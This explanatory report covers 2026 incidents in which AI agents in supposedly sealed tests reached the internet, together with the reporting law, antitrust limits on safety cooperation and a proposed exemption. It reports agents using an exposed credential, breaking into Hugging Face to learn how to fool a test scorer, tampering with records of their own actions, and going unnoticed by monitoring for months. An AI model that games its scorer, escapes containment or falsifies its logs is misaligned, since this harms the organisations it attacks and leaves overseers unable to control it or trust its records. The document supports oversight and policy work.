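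In one of these events, GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed on the internet. One company's incident can therefore worsen another's, which gives rivals a selfish reason to warn each other. AISI contained the activity about an hour after detecting it, but OpenAI did not hear about it until six days later.

### A contractor that works for several rivals

Irregular, a start-up based in Tel Aviv, tests unreleased models from several leading developers to see how dangerous they would be in an attacker's hands. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer alongside the three companies that had named it. The article overstates Irregular's role by tracing every incident known by then to its test environment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in OpenAI's own internal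 tests, and AISI ran its tests itself.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why several companies had similar cases. In one scenario, Irregular invented a company for models to attack, without realising the name matched a real internet domain. The test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake. Models from more than one customer attacked the real domain, treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular argues that its customers' later disclosures all concern this one fault. However, two of Anthropic's three breaches arose in other scenarios.

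If anyone had noticed the first attack on the real domain when it happened, Irregular could have withdrawn the scenario before another customer's model tried it. A contractor that works for rival developers can see when they share a fault and warn each of them. Irregular did this quickly once it understood the problem, taking two days to tell one customer about another's case.

Irregular was slower to inform the public because it waited for all the customers involved to make their statements first, out of respect for their own processes. Victims and customers could still hear from it privately, so the delay probably did little direct harm. But the public learned of one shared fault piecemeal, from three companies over six days, and other organisations that run such tests had to work out for themselves what to check. A contractor also has a commercial reason to let its paying customers speak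 first.

Irregular says the breaches were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and because the records of a hacking test are full of simulated attacks that ordinary monitoring software would also flag. Anthropic found all three breaches in two days by looking for signs that a model had reached the internet, rather than for suspicious behaviour in general. This suggests that finding them was manageable once someone knew what to look for.

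The contractor wants organisations to agree in advance how to coordinate after an incident and how to share sensitive evidence, such as records of a model's actions. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the contractor also plans to document each test's set-up more clearly and monitor its records better, but that it gave few details of what it had already fixed.

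### No sign of private warnings between developers

There is no public evidence that one developer privately warned another about any of these incidents. The known private warnings went between developers and other kinds of organisation: Anthropic warned Irregular, Irregular and AISI warned OpenAI, and OpenAI warned the owners of software and services its agents had used. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could have exchanged warnings through its confidential channel without outsiders knowing. But Anthropic says it began its search in response to OpenAI's public announcement, and it would probably have started sooner if it had received a useful warning before then.

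A private warning about Hugging Face would have gained very little time, since OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' role a day after discovering it. The better opportunity came in late May, when OpenAI knew its agents had reached the internet from tests meant to be sealed off, but knew of no attack on anyone. If it had told other developers then, and Anthropic had searched its records as fast as it did in July, Anthropic would have found any breaches from April nearly two months sooner and could have corrected the settings before later tests.

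Other developers might have ignored such a warning, because an agent that reaches the internet is less alarming than one that breaks into a company. OpenAI would also have had to recognise that what its team had seen was important. The Forum's agreement does not clearly cover near-misses, and it did not oblige OpenAI to tell anyone.

### What the law required

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives a frontier developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of event:

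- Death or injury that results when someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission.
- Death or injury that results when a developer loses control of a model.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
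- Deception by a model against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

A break-in that injures nobody and causes limited damage therefore counts under the law only if the model deceived its developer. The law probably didn't cover Anthropic's breaches, because the company found no sign that its models were trying to deceive it. OpenAI's case was closer, since its agents tried to falsify records of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test's automatic scorer, not the company, and that their behaviour did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

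If the attack on Hugging Face did count, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, the report was due by 4 August. If what one team saw in late May counted, the report was due in mid-June, before the attack began. The deadline would depend largely on whether a company "discovers" an incident when one employee sees it or when someone in charge understands it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for an initial report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

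| Result of the incident | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. If the July findings counted as serious breaches, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July and Anthropic's by 29 July. Neither company mentioned a report in its July announcement, though either could have filed one confidentially. The Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026.

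The AI Act may not have applied to all of this testing. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether the exemption covers a test that was meant to be sealed off but reached real systems. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, was also involved.

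Neither set of rules requires a developer to warn its rivals, and under both the reporting deadline runs only from the day the developer discovers the incident. A 15-day deadline would therefore not have shortened the 12 weeks or more that passed before Anthropic found its earliest breach. A duty to search test records regularly would have done more to reduce that delay.

Slow discovery also delays other legal duties. Under EU data protection law, an organisation that suffers a serious leak of personal data normally has 72 hours to tell its regulator after becoming aware of the leak. An organisation that has not noticed a break-in cannot notify its regulator until the developer tells it about the break-in.

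### Protecting victims and assigning blame

Anthropic found its breaches on a Friday, notified the victims the following Monday, and gave no reason for the gap. Even after three months, a delay of a few days matters because victims can't replace stolen credentials until they hear about the theft. Early notice is therefore useful even when the developer does not yet have a full account of what happened.

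The company gave a better reason for withholding most of the test records, saying that publishing more at that stage could harm the organisations its models had attacked. It promised to release one record with light redactions, and more when it could. Other developers could learn from the records how a model came to mistake a real company for an invented one without knowing the victim's name.

The companies disagreed about who was at fault. Meta blamed an error by its contractor. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its own. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stressed there had been no sophisticated escape and that it had no "current open issues". Anthropic's approach is more likely to encourage other companies to report their own problems.

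Not everyone was satisfied with the explanation that the incidents came from mistakes in a test's settings. In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such errors "unacceptable when the stakes are this high". The office asked for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose what goes wrong in tests, and warned that a future model could reach critical infrastructure. The settings explain how the models reached the internet, but they don't explain why nobody noticed for months.

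### What outside reviewers added

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave. OpenAI gave both groups about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. Their 91-page report appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account.

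METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They also found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had not earned. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to produce an answer for any task. OpenAI added in its own account that its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were trying to get around.

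This correction is useful to other developers because one that searched its records only for stolen answers could miss agents that were trying to deceive a scorer. The reviewers also said the agents made a large effort to tamper with the records of their own actions. Searches like Anthropic's depend on those records, so developers need copies that their agents cannot alter.

OpenAI limited the review to events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the late-May observations, most of the response to the 5 July outage, and the days when OpenAI discovered its agents' role. As a result, the only account of why OpenAI's early warnings did not reach the right people, the issue most relevant to information sharing, comes from the company itself. On 31 July, before either report appeared, a group of watchdog organisations and technology experts asked Congress to investigate. Unlike an invited reviewer,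 Congress can choose its own questions and demand documents.

Forlini points out that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Anthropic's account suggests that such instructions matter. Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access but set no limits on where they could search, and Anthropic thought clearer limits would probably have kept them off the internet. If OpenAI had published its instructions, other developers could have compared them with their own.

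Anthropic and METR discussed a broader review that would include all records of Anthropic's incidents and some access to the models involved. At the end of August, Anthropic was still planning the review.

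## Whether competition law lets the companies talk

OpenAI would probably not have broken competition law by telling its rivals in May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet from sealed tests. But an engineer who wanted to send that warning might have had to ask a lawyer first. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that because the law is unclear, companies' lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies, and that slow legal review discourages busy researchers from asking. Its authors helped shape a bill that would change the law, so they are not neutral. But OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also suggested for years that competition law makes it harder for them to share information.

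### How sharing information can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on the subject, bans agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output "per se", which means without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most other agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

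Safety can count for less in that weighing than an engineer would expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that low bids would lead to dangerous work. A developer would do better to argue that a shared safeguard improves the product for customers, which is a benefit competition law recognises.

Companies can also face competition claims without signing an agreement. Suppose two developers tell each other when their next models will be ready. Because neither expects a surprise release from the other, each can spend longer on testing but can also put off a price cut. Customers pay more in the meantime, and a court may treat the exchange as evidence of an unspoken agreement.

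The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and customers and rivals can sue too, usually for three times their losses. A promise from federal officials not to sue therefore removes only part of the risk.

### From a jailbreak to an agreed slowdown

The legal risk grows as the information moves from technical dangers towards business plans.

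| What one developer shares or agrees with another | Danger to competition | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|
| How a jailbreak works | Very little, because it says nothing about prices or plans | Safe |
| How to test for a dangerous ability | Little, unless the companies use the test to shut others out | Probably safe |
| What happened in an incident | The account may reveal an unreleased product or a customer | Probably safe without those details |
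| When the next model will come out | Rivals can compete less hard until then | Doubtful |
| An agreement to slow development | Customers get products later, or not at all | Very risky, and possibly illegal per se |

Felstead thinks that joint testing and incident sharing are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such cooperation under the rule of reason. Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, considers discussions of release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation legally riskier.

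Some exchanges belong in more than one row of the table. OpenAI and Anthropic did not test each other's unreleased models in 2025. Doing so would catch dangers earlier, but Felstead points out that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might infer sensitive facts about the market from it. Cross-testing therefore needs the most legal care when the models are unreleased.

Companies can reduce the legal risk of joint testing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. If they sign a joint research contract, courts must judge the work under the rule of reason. If they also notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, not three times as much. Felstead thinks this would probably cover shared red-teaming methods (ways of attacking a model to find its flaws) and technical benchmarks. But an engineer who finds a flaw that affects five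 companies needs to warn them that day, and may have no contract with any of them. The law also excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a joint pause.

### Four ways to pause

A pause raises the hardest legal question because it deliberately keeps a product from customers. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers stop work on a model, and on similar ones, when it fails a test for dangerous abilities. They describe four versions:

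1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because nobody has agreed to anything.
2. The developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails. A court could well treat this as an agreement to restrict output and condemn it per se.
3. Each developer makes a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This may still work like an agreement to restrict output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
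4. The law requires the pause. Developers that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

Unless a government acts, competition law is therefore most permissive when a company pauses alone, which is also the easiest kind of pause to abandon. The company can start again as soon as it fears a rival is catching up, and it has no right to check what the rival is doing.

Companies have already made offers that would test these distinctions. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic can say this on its own, but if a rival accepted and the two arranged to inspect each other, they would have something close to a contract. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop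 competing without anyone's consent, but that the other project would presumably have to agree to be helped, which could turn a unilateral promise into an agreement to restrict output.

Smaller delays raise the same problem. In June 2026 an executive order asked developers to give the government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Just Security describes a hypothetical in which several companies would allow more time, but each fears losing ground by doing it alone. They could fix this by agreeing on 90 days, but that would be an agreement to delay their products. Limiting a powerful model to trusted partners raises a similar problem. It can slow adversarial distillation only if every company with a comparable model does it, because a copier needs access to just one.

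### The precedent in cybersecurity

American companies once had the same worry about warning one another of hackers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers were advising some companies that sharing information about cyber threats with competitors might break antitrust law. The agencies replied in a joint statement that antitrust law did not, and should not, block legitimate sharing of this kind. They meant technical information, such as the traces an attack leaves and the defences against it, not prices, customers or business strategy.

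The statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law, so Congress went further 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act says that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another counter them, for cybersecurity purposes. It may not have changed much about what was legal, but it gave companies' lawyers a statute to rely on.

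The exemption has been less certain lately. Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years, let it lapse in October 2025 and revived it temporarily the next month. In July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office still described sharing information about cyber threats as permitted under current law. A company that wants to rely on the exemption has to check whether the latest extension has run out.

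The Act also covers only part of what AI developers might share. A developer can treat a hacker's theft of model weights as an ordinary cyber threat, but the Act is a poor fit for information about a model that deceives its own developer or could help someone make a biological weapon.

Officials have given AI developers less guidance than they gave companies facing hackers. By August 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC had published nothing specific to AI security. In December 2024, they had also withdrawn their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, in force since 2000. Those guidelines presumed that many joint projects were lawful if the partners together had no more than 20% of the market, but that presumption would not have helped the leading AI companies much.

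The effect of antitrust concerns is clearest in the companies' attempts to stop distillation, which require them to share information about suspicious customers. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told Congress that, because of these concerns, members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

Still, legal uncertainty does not fully explain the companies' silence. They could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says whether it would sue over a proposed arrangement. Felstead found no sign in 2025 that a frontier developer had asked for one about safety cooperation. He suggests that they may have feared a non-committal reply, which the department is free to give. A review also takes months, and even a favourable answer describes only what the department intends at the time. Despite these drawbacks,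 a company that badly wanted to share could have asked for one. Just Security acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart.

### The dispute over a waiver

The argument became more widely known after Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He urged developers to restrain work on the most advanced systems so that researchers could better understand the dangers. According to PYMNTS, he also called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competitors coordinate on safety without risking accusations of collusion.

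Sam Altman quickly embraced the essay, but OpenAI did not think a waiver was necessary. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that the three companies had been in contact about safety for several weeks. He compared this to cooperation between airlines. The comparison fits the sharing of incidents, but his argument has a limit, because airlines that agreed to run fewer flights would be in serious legal trouble.

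Current and former antitrust officials were mostly sceptical of an exemption. Mondaq collects their replies:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors.
- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products, and that AI had no exemption from them.
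- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety. He said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and his department was reportedly considering new guidance.
- Jonathan Kanter, who once held Woodward's job, said legitimate cooperation on safety needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it.

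Lehane and Kanter make the stronger argument about warnings. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Clear guidance from Woodward's department might be enough to speed up such exchanges. It would help less with Amodei's larger aim, a joint slowdown, because that is the kind of agreement courts are most likely to condemn, and private plaintiffs could sue over it whatever the department said. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is a much bigger request than permission to exchange warnings.

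Some smaller technology companies feared that a waiver would strengthen the industry's largest companies, and Cohere, a smaller AI developer, charged that the leaders would entrench themselves. A pause alone might instead help smaller developers by giving them time to catch up. The leaders would gain more if they could also write the safety rules, because Google can afford a test that costs several million dollars far more easily than a start-up can. The leaders could also share warnings only with each other, leaving smaller companies to discover the same flaws alone.

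Customers could also lose, because companies that agreed to train fewer new models could avoid much of the high cost of training while still selling their current ones. ProMarket gave a similar warning about the companies that cooperated over Claude Mythos Preview, saying that a defensive coalition must not become a front for an illegal cartel. These dangers are reasons to limit an exemption and supervise its use. They are weaker reasons to refuse one for sharing jailbreaks, since companies cannot easily raise prices by telling one another how an attack works.

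### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption with limits of this kind in July 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), applies to six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
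- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI becomes substantially harder for the people responsible for it to monitor, control or shut down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that makes one of these outcomes substantially more likely.
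- AI is open to unauthorised access that would create such a danger or benefit one of the four countries.

Companies could exchange information about these risks and help one another deal with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restrictions. They would not have to wait for approval.

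The bill covers dangers that arise during development and testing, and it covers potential as well as actual harm. A developer whose agent escaped from a test but damaged nothing could therefore warn its rivals under the fourth item. The Forum's agreement does not clearly cover near-misses like this.

Anyone who received information under the exemption would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. Companies could not use information sharing as a cover for fixing prices, dividing markets, organising a boycott, or exchanging prices or costs. The bill does not mention release dates, so companies might be able to share them if safety was their only reason. The exemption would be a defence rather than an immunity, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and exclusively for security.

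The "exclusively" condition could be the hardest of these to meet. The bill would let only an insubstantial part of a company's action serve any other purpose. A developer that warns a rival about a customer who is copying its model protects both national security and its own sales. A court would have to decide whether protecting sales was a purpose of the warning or only a side effect, and a cautious lawyer might still advise against sending it.

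The safeguards on joint delays depend heavily on the Justice Department. It could ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the delay was likely to make the listed risks worse overall, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. But the bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and it would keep the companies' notices secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not know that the leading developers had agreed to hold back their next models. Publishing the fact of a delay and its expected length, while keeping the dangerous details confidential, would make abuse easier to detect.

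The bill would allow sharing but not require it. It would not change foreign competition law, so companies that sell in Europe would still need legal advice on European rules.

Its sponsors tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment on 13 July, which the Senate set aside for possible later consideration (Congressional Record, 2026). They introduced the separate bill ten days later (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). On 15 September an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the defence bill. Two days later, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) wrote that senators "had secured" an exemption earlier in the year, which suggests that its place in the bill was no longer certain.

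On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a bipartisan push to add restrictions on chip exports to the final text of the defence bill, which Congress had still not settled. The exemption was therefore not yet law and could still be dropped from the bill. If Congress leaves it out, the sponsors will probably have to start again in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. George Whitesides, one of the bill's House sponsors, co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety there.

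### Telling someone other than a rival

Developers can avoid much of the legal risk by giving information to someone who does not compete with them. In his essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to having them, and OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could see unreleased models and internal records, and rivals would learn only what the evaluator published. Because each company made its own promise, neither promise depends on an exemption from competition law.

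The legal position could change if one evaluator worked inside several companies. The evaluator would have to avoid passing one company's release plans to another. If each company also promised to pause whenever the evaluator found a danger at any of them, the arrangement would closely resemble Alaga and Schuett's version with a shared auditor.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to reports cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), they hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Companies would probably have to disclose test results and incidents, but it is unclear from the reports whether the authority, the auditors or other members would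 receive them, or what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. The lack of oversight matters for competition law as well as for public trust. The companies modelled their plan on FINRA, the stockbrokers' body, which has a government supervisor. Without such a supervisor, a rule that no member may release a model until it passes a test is an agreement among competitors about when to sell their products. Courts generally judge standard-setting under the rule of reason, but they would look closely at a standard that three leading companies wrote and a smaller competitor could not meet.

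The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 commits the companies to less. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Information would therefore move from a company's engineers to its auditor and directors, but not to its rivals. However, the accord includes SpaceXAI, which is not in the Forum, and officials discussed the undisclosed cryptographic findings with the signatories at a meeting in December. The accord could become a useful way for the government to reach companies that do not talk to one another.

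The Paris call of November 2026 includes a pledge of early warning. Each company warned of a danger can still decide for itself what to do, so such a pledge should be easier to reconcile with competition law than a promise to slow down together. The companies would still be safer leaving launch plans out of the warnings.

Governments can also collect warnings and pass them on. Lau and colleagues report that in July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for security flaws that AI discovers. The same month, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

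A legal duty would go further, because companies that share information or delay a release because the law requires it need no antitrust exemption. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and Trump had strongly opposed new restrictions on AI.
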